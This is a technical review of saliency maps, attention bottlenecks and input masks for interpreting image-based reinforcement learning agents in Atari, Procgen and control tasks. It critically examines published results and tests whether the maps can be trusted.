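In the standard Atari network, the three convolutional layers together act like a 36-pixel window that moves across an 84-pixel image in steps of 8. This gives seven cells across the image, each 12 pixels wide once the attention map is stretched to the image's size. The leftmost window covers the first 36 pixels, so its centre is at pixel 18, but the map marks it at pixel 6, which is too far left by 12 pixels, or a seventh of the image's width. The rightmost mark is 12 pixels too far right, and the middle one is in the correct place. If the windows were side by side without overlapping, the displacement would be zero.

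A second problem with overlapping windows is that several cells can cover the same object, and the attention may settle on any of them. This probably explains an error the paper points out in Mott's agent, where the marks for the Space Invaders enemies are too far to the upper left in one map and too far to the lower left in another. Stretching moves a given cell by the same amount in every map, so it can't shift one mark up and another down.

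The proposed remedy, the Interpretable Feature Extractor, has two modules. The first uses non-overlapping convolutions, so each cell depends only on its own square of the image. Two small layers give each cell a score, softmax turns the scores into weights, and the module multiplies each cell's features by its weight. The second module processes the weighted cells with ordinary overlapping convolutions, which learn more efficiently than non-overlapping ones. The cells keep their positions because the agent doesn't add them up, and the agent produces one attention map instead of four.

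The outline of each mark is now exact, but cells with low weights still reach the second module, so some information can leak through. The agent also receives four consecutive frames stacked together, so a moving ball leaves a streak on the map, and a viewer can't tell which frame the agent relied on.

The researchers trained agents on all 57 games for 50 million frames each:

| Agent | Mean | Median |
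|---|---|---|
| No attention | 922% | 140% |
| Attention with overlapping windows | 955% | 146% |
| First module only | 896% | 134% |
| Both modules | 944% | 157% |

(The paper labels the two columns the other way round, but a median of 944% would mean at least half the games scored that high, so the mean could not be as low as 157%.) Exact marks therefore seem to reduce performance only slightly. The full agent also scored slightly higher than Mott's on six games, with a mean of 1,970% against 1,797%.

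The evidence for better readings is weaker. The researchers report clear and accurate maps in all 57 games, but they judged this by eye, noting that no standard benchmark for interpretability exists. They did not change the marked squares to see whether the actions changed. The maps also blurred when an agent got stuck doing nothing in front of a static screen, and the researchers had to repeat training in games such as Tennis and Montezuma's Revenge.

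### Masks on the pixels

A mask avoids both blur and displacement if it is applied to the image before the rest of the network. The policy then receives M(s) ⊙ s, where s is the image, M(s) is its mask, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so a mask value of 0 turns a pixel black.

*MaDi* (Grooten, Tomilin and colleagues, 2023) adds such a mask to an agent with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from an action in a given situation. The Masker, a small convolutional network placed before both, adds about 10,000 parameters, or 0.2% of the total.

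Grooten and colleagues call a pixel a distraction if it could take any value without changing the best policy or the expected reward. They argue that an agent can safely mask all such pixels, but the definition applies to only one pixel at a time. If a ball consists of 20 pixels, changing any one of them will rarely change the best action, so each may count as a distraction. Masking all 20 would still hide the ball. The definition therefore motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

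Nothing in MaDi's training directly rewards a small mask. The Masker learns only from the critic's prediction error. If it hides something important, the critic's estimates get worse, so training makes those pixels visible again. For irrelevant pixels, the agent needs data augmentation, which here means blending each training image with a random photograph:

augmented image = 0.5 × game image + 0.5 × photograph

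During training, a different photograph covers the same situation each time it comes up, but the correct estimate stays the same. The critic's task becomes easier if the Masker darkens the areas where only the photograph varies.

The researchers trained agents on six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The training scenes had a plain background. The hardest background test replaced it with videos the agents had never seen and also removed the visible floor. The average scores, out of a possible 1,000, show how much depends on the photographs:

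| | Without photographs | With photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 175 | 481 |
| Mask | 183 | 664 |

The mask adds only 8 points by itself, but 183 together with the photographs. Grooten and colleagues say that MaDi learns its masks from the reward signal alone. That is true of the Masker's loss function, but much of the information about what is irrelevant comes from the photographs.

The kind of augmentation also matters. When the researchers distorted the training images with a random filter instead, the average fell to 156. A third method, which requires someone to set colour thresholds for the environment, reached 751 but occasionally produced completely black masks. The researchers' choice of which changes the agent should ignore partly determines what the mask hides.

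Grooten and colleagues also tested MaDi on a real robot arm that had to move its camera towards a red dot on a screen. With videos playing behind the dot, MaDi earned 0.74 points per step near the end of each episode, compared with 0.47 for an agent with the same augmentation but no mask. The mask kept the dot bright but only slightly dimmed much of the rest of the image. A mask can evidently help a policy without singling out a small region that a viewer could take as the basis for an action. The researchers also tried masks with only the values 0 and 1, which would be easier to read, but found them harder to train.

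Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, use masks in a different way. Their agent calculates a saliency map from the critic during training, by measuring how strongly small changes in each input value would affect the estimate. It keeps the top 5%, or the top 2% in tasks with small bodies, and sets the rest of the mask to zero. Training then adds two requirements to the usual ones. First, the critic should give the same estimate for the masked image as for the full one. If Q is the estimate for image s and action a, the penalty is

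(Q(s, a) − Q(M ⊙ s, a))²

Second, the network must predict the mask of the original image from a version blended with a random photograph, which encourages it to recognise the important pixels against any background. The two requirements support each other, because the first sharpens the saliency maps and the second trains the network on them. On five control tasks with the hardest video backgrounds, the average score rose from 126 to 362 with the first requirement alone, to 375 with the second alone, and to 747 with both. The best competing method reached 468.

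Bertoin and colleagues chose the percentages that set the size of this mask after a quick look at example masks, so the size is not a finding about the task. With 5% instead of 2%, the score on the hardest backgrounds fell from 569 to 457 in the cart-pole task but stayed about the same in a ball-and-cup task.

Grooten and colleagues compared both kinds of mask with an agent that used the same photographs but no mask, over six tasks and five training runs each:

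| Test | No mask | Saliency-guided | MaDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background, as in training | 875 | 789 | 865 |
| Video background, floor visible | 845 | 778 | 863 |
| Video background, no floor | 481 | 626 | 664 |
| Video background, moving camera, changing colours | 363 | 473 | 459 |

Masks hardly help when the scene resembles the training images, but they make a large difference when it doesn't. Neither method is clearly better on the two hard tests. The saliency-guided agent's score of 626 is well below the 747 that Bertoin and colleagues report, partly because the two papers use different sets of tasks. They also repeat actions differently. Grooten and colleagues repeated each action four times in every task, while Bertoin and colleagues repeated it only twice in the task of spinning an object with a finger. When Bertoin and colleagues tried four repeats in every task, their score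 for the spinning task fell from 822 to 540, close to the 554 that Grooten and colleagues measured.

### What a dark area guarantees

These maps look alike on the screen, but the same dark area supports different conclusions:

| Reading | What a dark area guarantees | How it can still affect the action |
|---|---|---|
| Hard selection (AttentionAgent) | Nothing from its patches reaches the controller | Its pixels take part in the ranking |
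| Soft attention on overlapping cells (Mott's agent) | Its cells have low weights | Many low weights add up, and bright cells nearby also cover its pixels |
| Soft attention on separate squares (Interpretable Feature Extractor) | Its squares have low weights | Weakened features still reach the next layers, and every square affects the softmax |
| Pixel mask (MaDi) | The policy receives its pixels only in dimmed form, or not at all if the mask is zero | Dimmed pixels still carry information, and hidden pixels help determine the mask |
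| Saliency-guided training | Nothing | The policy receives the whole image |

Bertoin and colleagues call their agent interpretable by design because it outputs a predicted saliency map with each action. The prediction is convenient, but it doesn't guarantee that the highlighted pixels determined the action. It estimates a saliency map that is itself an estimate of which pixels matter, and that map shows what affects the critic's value estimate, while the actor chooses the action.

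MaDi's map is much closer to the policy's real input, but a nearly black pixel in it may still matter. The function that produces the mask values approaches zero without reaching it. If the mask dims a pixel to a tenth of its brightness, the next layer can in principle restore it by multiplying by ten. Even a pixel that the mask hides completely can affect the mask values around it. For example, the Masker could black out a fireball and brighten a ring around it, and the policy could then dodge the fireball without ever receiving its pixels.

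The Masker's small size limits such effects. Its three layers use 3-by-3-pixel filters, so each mask value depends on an area of only 7 by 7 pixels, and a hidden pixel can change the mask no more than three pixels away. Horsch and colleagues object that input masks are computed from the whole image and may fail in unfamiliar scenes. Each mask value in MaDi depends on much less of the image than that, although an unfamiliar texture could still make it wrong. The small area also limits what the mask can express. Apart from effects at the image's edge, identical objects get the same mask values wherever they are, and the Masker can't detect motion because it processes each frame separately. It can mark everything that looks like a fireball, but it can't pick out the one that is about to hit the player.

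## How much of the image does a task need?

Marking a few places on an image can explain an action only if those places are enough to determine it. Tang and colleagues built AttentionAgent on the premise that a small fraction of the image is enough, but whether it is depends on the game as well as the agent.

Horsch and colleagues define the property with an equation. If s is the full observation and φ(s) is a subset of its parts that can change from frame to frame, a policy π is sparse-dependent when

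π(s) = π(φ(s))

In other words, the policy chooses the same action from the subset as from the whole image. A subset missing only one pixel could satisfy the equation, so the definition also includes an informal condition that, in most situations, the policy must need far fewer parts than the image contains.

Horsch and colleagues place games on a spectrum from reactive games to mazes, and use two Procgen games as opposite examples. In Dodgeball, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, the player moves through a room with walls and enemies. Touching a wall ends the game, and the enemies occasionally throw balls. Most of the time the player only has to react to what is nearby. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, and Horsch and colleagues argue that it needs to know almost every location in the maze to do so.

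Neither example is quite that simple. The Dodgeball player must also hit every enemy with balls and then reach a platform to earn a large bonus, so distant objects sometimes matter. Maze generates its levels with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. The cells on the route from the mouse to its goal would be enough to show which way it should go, and a short route covers only a small part of the maze. But to find that route, an agent has to rule out the side passages, and it may need most of the image to do so.

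The equation does not limit how much of the image φ can use to choose the subset. At the extreme, φ could solve the whole maze and mark one cell next to the mouse. The policy would then need only that cell, and a viewer would learn nothing about why the mouse should go there. The same loophole exists in the text classifiers whose selector computes the answer and encodes it in the positions of the words.

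### Playing through a small window

Hiding most of the screen is one way to test how much of it a game requires. In *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022), agents saw the game only through a limited window that they could move around. Their scores generally fell a lot, and in BeamRider and Qbert some were no better than random play. In BeamRider, an agent that keeps the window on its own ship sees the enemies' bullets but not the enemies. In Qbert, the player has to step on every block of a pyramid, and the last few are usually outside the window.

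These results show that one small connected region is not enough, but a few scattered ones might be. Ten patches could cover the player's ship and several enemies, so BeamRider may well have a good sparse-dependent policy.

Shang and Ryoo (2023), in *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, had more success with windows of 20 by 20, 30 by 30 and 50 by 50 pixels on 84 by 84 Atari images, or about 6%, 13% and 35% of the image. The agent chooses where to look at each step, and a memory combines its latest glimpses. After one million training steps, an agent with the largest window and a coarse view of the rest of the screen beat an agent with the full view in 13 of 26 games. But this was early in training, and the agents with windows learned more slowly than the full-view agent, which scored about four times as high after five million steps as after one million.

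### Masks on pairs of tokens

Horsch and colleagues give the agent the whole image and restrict how the network processes it. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of tokens. Each token is a list of features describing one area of the image, with a code for that area's position. Several layers of self-attention then pass information between the tokens. A final attention step combines them into a single output, which an ordinary network turns into an action.

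In ordinary self-attention, every token reads from every other token, even if the weight is tiny. Here the network first decides, for every pair and in every layer, whether token i may read from token j at all:

M(i, j) = 1 with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ + β), and 0 otherwise

The function σ converts any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes 88%. The q and k are extra queries and keys used only for this purpose, and β affects how many pairs are open at the start of training. When M(i, j) is 0, the pair's weight is exactly zero, so no information passes through it, whereas the dark cells of a soft attention map still let some through. Training follows the gradient of a smooth approximation, while the network uses the sampled values.

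The idea comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), a network that predicts how the objects in a scene will move. Two billiard balls, for example, affect each other only when they are about to collide, so the masks should be open only then. Lei and colleagues argue that soft attention cannot reliably reveal such relations, because a network can predict a ball's movement correctly as long as the other ball gets some weight, even if an irrelevant object gets more. A threshold on the weights could therefore remove the other ball and leave the irrelevant object.

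### Counting the open paths

Closing one pair does not separate two tokens if the information can take a detour. Token 1 may pass something to token 2 in the first layer, and token 2 may pass it on to token 3 in the second. Lei and colleagues keep track of such detours with a path matrix:

P = (M_L + I) … (M₂ + I)(M₁ + I)

M₁ is the first layer's table of zeros and ones, and M_L is the last layer's. The identity matrix I is included because each layer adds its result to what a token already contains, so every token keeps a route to itself. The entry in row i and column j of P is the number of routes from input token j to output token i.

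Take two tokens and two layers. In the first layer, the only open pair lets token 2 read from token 1. In the second, the only open pair lets token 1 read from token 2. The tables, with the identity added, and their product are:

| | M₁ + I: from token 1 | from token 2 | M₂ + I: from token 1 | from token 2 | P: from token 1 | from token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To token 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
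| To token 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 2 in the top row of P means that information from token 1 can end up in token 1 in two ways. It can stay there through both layers, or move to token 2 and come back. If the last attention step reads only from token 1, the top row counts all the paths to the action, two from token 1 and one from token 2.

With every pair open, there would be 18 paths, so 3/18 or about 17% are open in the example. Horsch and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective that pushes this fraction towards a chosen target α:

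penalty = (α − open paths / all possible paths)²

With α = 0.05, the penalty in the example is (0.05 − 0.167)², or about 0.014. Training averages it over many observations.

Lei and colleagues minimise the number of paths, on the condition that the network still predicts as well as a fully connected one. The number of paths that remain therefore depends on what the predictions require, whereas researchers set α, like the K in AttentionAgent, in advance. Applying Lei's rule to policies would come closer to measuring how much of the image a task needs.

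The fraction of open paths can also be much smaller than the fraction of the image that reaches the output. In the example, five-sixths of the paths are closed, but both tokens still reach the output. The gap between the two fractions grows with the size of the network. With n tokens and L layers there are n(n + 1)^L possible paths, so 64 tokens and two layers would give 270,400. If the network closed every pair in both layers and left only the last step open, each token would keep its one direct route, and the whole image would reach the output through 0.02% of the paths.

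The share of open paths also sets a minimum number of tokens that the network must use. If only 23 of the 64 tokens could reach the output, they would have at most 23 × 24² = 13,248 paths, or 4.9% of all paths. A network of this size that keeps 5% of its paths open must therefore use more than a third of its tokens. With one layer instead of two, the minimum would be just over a fifth. This makes a target of α = 0.05 much less strict than it sounds, and than AttentionAgent's ten patches out of 529.

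### Why the mask itself must generalise

Researchers often remove information from an agent's input so that it relies less on details peculiar to the training levels. Horsch and colleagues point out that the network that removes the information has also learned from those levels, so it can fail on new ones too. An input mask, as in MaDi or saliency-guided training, is in their account a function of the entire image:

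M̂(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

If a mask that depends on the whole image has learned to hide the left side of the room whenever a certain background appears, a similar background on a new level could make it hide an approaching ball. A pairwise mask M(xᵢ, xⱼ) depends only on two tokens. On a new level, the walls may be in different places, but most pairs of tokens can still look as they did in training. For example, if the tokens that show the player and a ball look the same as before, the mask between them stays the same.

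This guarantee is strict only in the first layer. From the second layer on, each token also contains any information it has received from other tokens, so a mask between two tokens may depend on many parts of the image. Horsch and colleagues reply that sparse early layers limit how much information the tokens have received. That is true, but the path fraction alone doesn't ensure that a mask depends on only a few parts of the image.

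(Their formula for when a token disappears from the input also needs a correction. It multiplies the mask values M(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all j, so the product is zero as soon as one pair is closed. According to their description, a token disappears only when all its pairs are closed, which corresponds to 1 − Π(1 − M(xᵢ, xⱼ)).)

The description of input masks as dependent on the whole image fits some networks better than others. Horsch and colleagues use the MaDi setup of Grooten and colleagues for their comparison, and each mask value in that setup depends on only 7 by 7 pixels, or 1.2% of a Procgen image. If such a mask generalises poorly, dependence on the whole image cannot be the reason.

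### Scores on unseen levels

Horsch and colleagues trained agents on ten of the 16 Procgen games. They trained each agent for 25 million steps on 200 levels, then tested it on 100 unseen levels. They repeated this with ten random seeds and set α to 0.05. The three comparison agents used the same convolutional feature extractor and PPO settings. They were a plain convolutional network (CNN), an agent with attention but no masks, and an agent with the same attention preceded by an input mask.

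For comparison, the table includes a column from Cobbe and colleagues, who trained agents with the observations blanked out to find what score is trivially achievable. The values in that column are for Procgen's easy setting, for which they recommend 200 training levels and 25 million steps.

| Game | Blind agent | CNN | Dense attention | Input mask | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 1 | 2.35 | 11.32 | 11.96 | 21.61 |
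| Chaser | 0.5 | 6.12 | 2.71 | 2.25 | 8.73 |
| Climber | 2 | 5.01 | 5.71 | 5.54 | 6.76 |
| CoinRun | 5 | 8.92 | 8.42 | 8.21 | 8.84 |
| Dodgeball | 1.5 | 2.19 | 3.85 | 4.86 | 10.95 |
| FruitBot | −1.5 | 27.68 | 30.07 | 29.61 | 30.74 |
| Heist | 3.5 | 1.98 | 2.62 | 2.74 | 4.12 |
| Leaper | 3 | 3.71 | 8.88 | 8.39 | 9.11 |
| Maze | 5 | 4.69 | 4.88 | 4.49 | 5.41 |
| StarPilot | 2.5 | 42.56 | 36.69 | 38.43 | 46.38 |

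Sparse attention scored highest in nine games. Its clearest lead was in Dodgeball, where it scored more than twice as high as any other agent. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) had compared eight methods under the same training conditions in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, and none scored above 4.2 in Dodgeball. They wondered whether the game required a completely different approach.

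In CoinRun, sparse attention performs about as well as the plain CNN. This is a little surprising, because Horsch and colleagues use this type of coin-collecting scene to explain sparse dependence. However, the player always starts at the far left and the coin is always at the far right, so a policy that uses the whole image can also do well. The CNN already scores 8.92 out of a maximum of 10, which leaves little room for improvement.

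The gain in Maze is small. The difference between 5.41 and 4.88 is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be chance. A solved maze is worth 10 points, so the sparse agent solved about 54% of the unseen mazes. The blind agent solved about half, presumably because many mazes are small enough to solve by wandering around, and the other three agents solved slightly fewer. Zisselman and colleagues reached 8.3 with the same number of training levels, using an agent that explores whenever several separately trained policies disagree. Too much visual information was therefore probably not the main obstacle in Maze.

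### Was it the mask that generalised?

The scores on the training levels complicate the argument about input masks:

| | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball, input mask | 6.81 | 4.86 |
| Dodgeball, sparse attention | 13.24 | 10.95 |
| Maze, input mask | 6.34 | 4.49 |
| Maze, sparse attention | 9.77 | 5.41 |

In Dodgeball, the agent with sparse attention leads the agent with the input mask by 6.4 points on the training levels and by 6.1 on unseen ones. The mask's main fault is therefore probably not that it fails on new levels, since the gap would then be smaller on the training levels. In Maze, the sparse agent loses more points on new levels than the agent with the input mask does, though it also starts from a higher score.

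Horsch and colleagues could answer that a mask must also generalise from one training level to another. Cobbe and colleagues found something similar. Their agents' training scores often rose when they added more levels, which they attribute partly to agents generalising within the training set. The scores fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if sparse attention were easier to train. Separating the two would require measuring the masks themselves, for example by moving a distant wall and checking whether the mask around the player changes.

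The input mask may also have been at a disadvantage. Grooten and colleagues found that the mask hardly helped until they blended random photographs into the training images, and Horsch and colleagues do not mention doing this.

### Using little of the image can mean memorising

The sparse agent solved about 98% of its training mazes but only 54% of new ones, so restricting the paths did not stop it from memorising. In an extreme case of the same problem, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and the cheese completely and gave their agent a memory. The agent could then work out which of 128 training mazes it was in by trying to move and remembering where it got stuck. It solved 85% of those mazes, but on new ones it did about as well as random play.

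An agent that sees the walls could recognise a maze even more easily. Eight well-chosen places, each either wall or passage, have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which in principle is enough to tell 200 training mazes apart. A policy that had memorised the solutions would need only those places and the position of the mouse, so it would be sparse-dependent on the training levels. A picture that marked those places would correctly show what the policy used, but it would mislead a viewer who took the marks for obstacles the mouse was avoiding. Testing the agent on unseen levels is therefore necessary before reading a small set of marks as a strategy for the task.

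Horsch and colleagues expected something like this at very low values of α, where the policy would have to fall back on small details specific to each level. They varied α to find out how much sparsity helps. In Dodgeball, every level of sparsity they tried improved the score on unseen levels. In Maze, sparsity made much less difference. A wide range of values worked about equally well, and they report similar effects in the other games. This makes the method convenient, since α doesn't need exact tuning, but it also makes the best-scoring α a poor estimate of how much of the image a game needs. They say that the ideal value is unknown.

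### What the attention pictures add

Horsch and colleagues also drew maps of the total attention each area of the image receives. They show one training scene and one unseen scene from Dodgeball for each of the three attention agents:

| Agent | Training scene | Unseen scene |
|---|---|---|
| Dense attention | Player, enemies and some parts of the room's structure | Player and several enemies |
| Input mask | Area around the player and some of the structure | Area around the player and other places with no apparent meaning |
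| Sparse attention | Only the player's surroundings | The areas the player is facing |

They conclude that the sparse agent picks out features that carry over to new levels. The maps are consistent with Dodgeball being a reactive game, and it makes sense for the agent to look at the area in front of the player because the player can only throw in that direction. They print the corresponding maps for Maze but do not describe what these show.

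Two scenes per game are too few to show what an agent usually attends to. The tokens are coarse, and the maps have the same blur as those of Mott's agent. The researchers judged the maps by eye and did not move an enemy or repaint a wall to see whether the agent's action changed.

The path matrix could be more reliable than these maps. A token with no open path cannot pass anything to the output, however bright or dark it looks on an attention map. In the first layer, a change in such a token can only open or close its own connections, whereas a change in a patch that AttentionAgent discards can alter the ranking of all the others. A picture of the tokens with at least one open path would therefore show which parts of the image the action could depend on. With α = 0.05, those tokens might cover a large part of the image.

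## How are the important regions found in a policy that sees the whole image, and can the maps be trusted?

Most agents that learn from images have no bottleneck or mask, so researchers have to look for the important regions after training. Saulières counts 32 works that use saliency maps to explain an agent's actions. Of these, 15 rely on attention, 10 change parts of the image and 7 use gradients. Each map gives every area of the image a number, but what the number measures depends on the method.

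### Gradients

A gradient map measures how steeply the network's output rises or falls when a pixel changes slightly. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it for an agent that estimates Q(s, a), the future reward it can expect after taking action a in image s:

w = ∂Q(s, a) / ∂s

The result w has one entry per pixel. If a pixel's entry is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the estimate by about 0.03. A network with several outputs has one such list per output, and together the lists form a table called the Jacobian, which is why many papers use the term Jacobian saliency. Computing the whole map takes little compute because it needs only one backward pass through the network.

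But a slope describes only very small changes. Suppose the estimate rises as a ball gets brighter and levels off before the ball reaches its normal brightness. The slope at normal brightness is zero, so the ball looks dark on the map, even though deleting it would change the estimate a lot. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) add in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that gradients can reflect physically meaningless changes, which turn the frame into an image the game would never produce.

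### Blurring one area at a time

Greydanus and colleagues instead blur a small area and measure how much the policy's outputs change. If I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it, the altered frame is

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The importance of the point is half the squared change in the policy's outputs before softmax:

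S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

For example, if the blur changes a policy's two outputs from 2.0 and 0.5 to 1.2 and 0.9, the score is ½ × (0.8² + 0.4²) = 0.40. The researchers calculate a score for every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 image, so one map requires 256 altered frames. They make a second map in the same way from the critic's estimate of future reward.

The score counts changes in the policy's outputs even when they make no difference to the action. In the example, the blur lowers the first action's probability from 82% to 57%. If it had lowered both outputs by 1, the score would have been 1.00, but the probability would have stayed at 82%, because softmax depends only on the differences between outputs. The score can also miss empty areas that matter to the agent. Blurring a patch of uniform colour doesn't change it, so the patch scores zero even if the agent depends on it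 being empty.

The method also blurs only the current frame, although these agents have an LSTM that stores information from earlier frames. In Pong, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to the game's predictability and conclude that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that beats this one opponent. But an agent that relied heavily on the ball could produce a similar map, because blurring the ball for one frame removes little information if the LSTM has stored the ball's recent position.

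The best evidence for the blur method comes from agents with a known flaw. The researchers trained agents to imitate an expert player in three games. Some agents saw a pattern of dots at the top of the frame that encoded the expert's most likely action, while control agents saw random dots. All of them played at least as well as a human, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps clearly differed in all three games, because only the flawed agents depended on the dots.

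They then asked 31 students which of two Breakout agents had the more robust strategy. After watching ordinary videos, 11 chose the control agent and 15 the flawed one. After watching the same videos with saliency maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 the flawed one. No comparison group watched the videos twice without maps, so part of the change could have come from the second viewing. However, many students cited the dots as their reason for switching.

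### Removing whole objects

Li and colleagues argue that people think in objects, so a map should score objects instead of pixels. Their program finds objects by comparing the frame with small template images that a person has prepared. It paints over one object with the background colour to get a new image s′, and compares the two estimates:

w = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

If the estimate is 10 with a ghost in the picture and 12 without it, the ghost scores −2. Li and colleagues call objects with positive scores "good" and those with negative scores "bad". *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* presents the same kind of map.

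Object maps are easier to read than pixel maps, but they can mark only objects for which someone has prepared a template. An object can also score high without affecting which action the agent chooses. For example, removing a piece of fruit may lower the estimated reward for moving left and for moving right by the same amount, which leaves the choice unchanged.

### Dividing up the output

Layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't change the image. It takes the network's output as a total and divides it among the units of the previous layer, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015) defines the method by the condition that the total stays the same in every layer. A common way of meeting this condition is

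Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σₖ qₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, and qᵢⱼ is how much unit i in the layer below contributed to it. Suppose an output of 6 comes from two hidden units that contributed 4 and 2. Pixel A supplied three quarters of the first unit's input, and pixel B supplied the rest and all of the second unit's input. Pixel A then gets 3, and pixel B gets 1 + 2 = 3.

According to *Software for dataset-wide XAI*, several other methods follow the same principle. But a method can preserve the total and still assign the shares incorrectly, for example by giving all 6 points to a corner of the sky. Researchers also have to choose rules for negative contributions and for the first layer, and different rules can produce different maps from the same network.

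### Learning a mask for a finished agent

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, train a second network, SSINet, to find a small part of the image that is enough to reproduce the agent's actions. They first train the agent normally and record 50,000 images with the actions it chose. They then freeze the agent and train SSINet to output a mask M for each image s by minimising

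½ ‖π(M ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖M‖₁

The first term penalises any change in the agent's action when the mask covers the image. The second adds up the mask values, so a larger α produces a smaller mask. SSINet reuses the agent's own convolutional layers and learns only the part that turns their output into a mask. SSINet leaves the agent unchanged, unlike the masks built into agents such as MaDi.

A black pixel has the value 0, so multiplying it by any mask value leaves it black, and SSINet can mask out black objects without affecting the agent. This was a problem in Tennis, where an important feature is black. Shi and colleagues solved it by adding a small value to every pixel.

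To compare the masks with other maps, they trained new policies that could use only the pixels each method had marked. The scores are averages over five training runs:

| Game | SSINet | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

SSINet marks the most useful pixels for playing these games. However, the new policies could learn to play from pixels that the original agent ignored, so their scores don't show that the masks are faithful to that agent.

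Shi and colleagues trained an agent on one map in Duckietown, a simulator in which a small robot car follows a lane, and tested it on ten, with and without the mask. With the mask, the agent earned more reward on nine of the ten, and they conclude that the mask keeps what is relevant and filters out the rest. But if hiding the background improves the driving, the background must have been affecting the original agent's actions. The mask therefore shows what is enough to drive well, but leaves out some of what the agent responds to.

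SSINet might also find shortcuts. Its masked images only have to make a frozen network choose the same action it chose for the full image, and they are unlike the images that network was trained on. A small pattern of bright pixels could trigger the right action even if the network normally relies on something else.

The masks may also explain some failures. On two unfamiliar maps, the agent had to turn left at a corner surrounded by grass and a lake. The mask gradually moved from the white line at the edge of the road to the lake and the grass, and the agent got stuck. Shi and colleagues call this "attention shift" and treat it as the cause. The sequence fits their account, but they did not test it by repainting the lake to see whether the agent would then make the turn.

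### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers used such maps before 2020. Their 46 claims came from 11 papers, out of 90 that they searched:

| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Perturbation, such as blurring | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Built-in attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
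| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

One of the three tested claims concerned an agent that seemed to have memorised Pacman's positions. The researchers put an extra pellet next to its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it. Some of the untested claims were too vague for such a test, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend that each claim state what is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should follow.

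Atrey and colleagues also object to the way the maps alter images. Blurring a ball changes the pixels but leaves the ball unchanged in the game's state. The game could not have produced the altered frame, so researchers may learn little about normal play from the network's response to it. Atrey and colleagues prefer to change the game's state and have the game render the new image. They used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object.

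Changes to the image also need to be chosen with care. Mirroring the whole Breakout screen preserves the relations between ball, paddle and bricks, so an agent that understood the game should respond in the mirrored way. But moving the player may alter several relevant things at once, and then nobody can tell which of them changed the agent's behaviour.

### The tunnel in Breakout

Strong Breakout agents often knock a narrow tunnel through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball bounce above the wall and score quickly. Greydanus and colleagues found that the place for the tunnel became bright on the critic's map within 20 frames and stayed bright for the next 70. Many people have taken such behaviour as a sign that agents learn to aim at tunnels.

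Atrey and colleagues trained a Breakout agent whose maps also showed a bright tunnel, and then shifted the bricks sideways. If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the brightness should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the tunnel dimmed when they shifted the bricks left and brightened when they shifted them right. The paddle's position on the right might have explained this difference, so they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left. The pattern around the tunnel still did not match the original. They conclude that the tunnel's brightness depended at least partly on its location.

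This refutes the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are, but it doesn't show that the original map was wrong. The agent may have learned to use a tunnel only where its own play usually created one, in which case the map correctly marked something that affected its outputs. The test also only compared maps with each other, and didn't measure whether the agent sent the ball towards the new tunnel.

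### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along a network of paths while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as bright on the maps as the player. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to track its place in a memorised route, since the game always unfolds the same way.

They changed the displayed number in four ways and ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 time steps. The agent collected different amounts of reward under every change, usually because it died early, while the brightness of the score display stayed very close to the original. They also calculated how closely the change in reward over time correlated with the change in brightness:

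| Displayed score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the strongest correlation, 0.286, accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper's text describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but in its appendix only one, 0.041, is insignificant. Neither version is very reliable, because the calculation treats 1,000 successive moments as independent. The researchers also set the brightness to zero after the agent died, which could create some correlation by itself.

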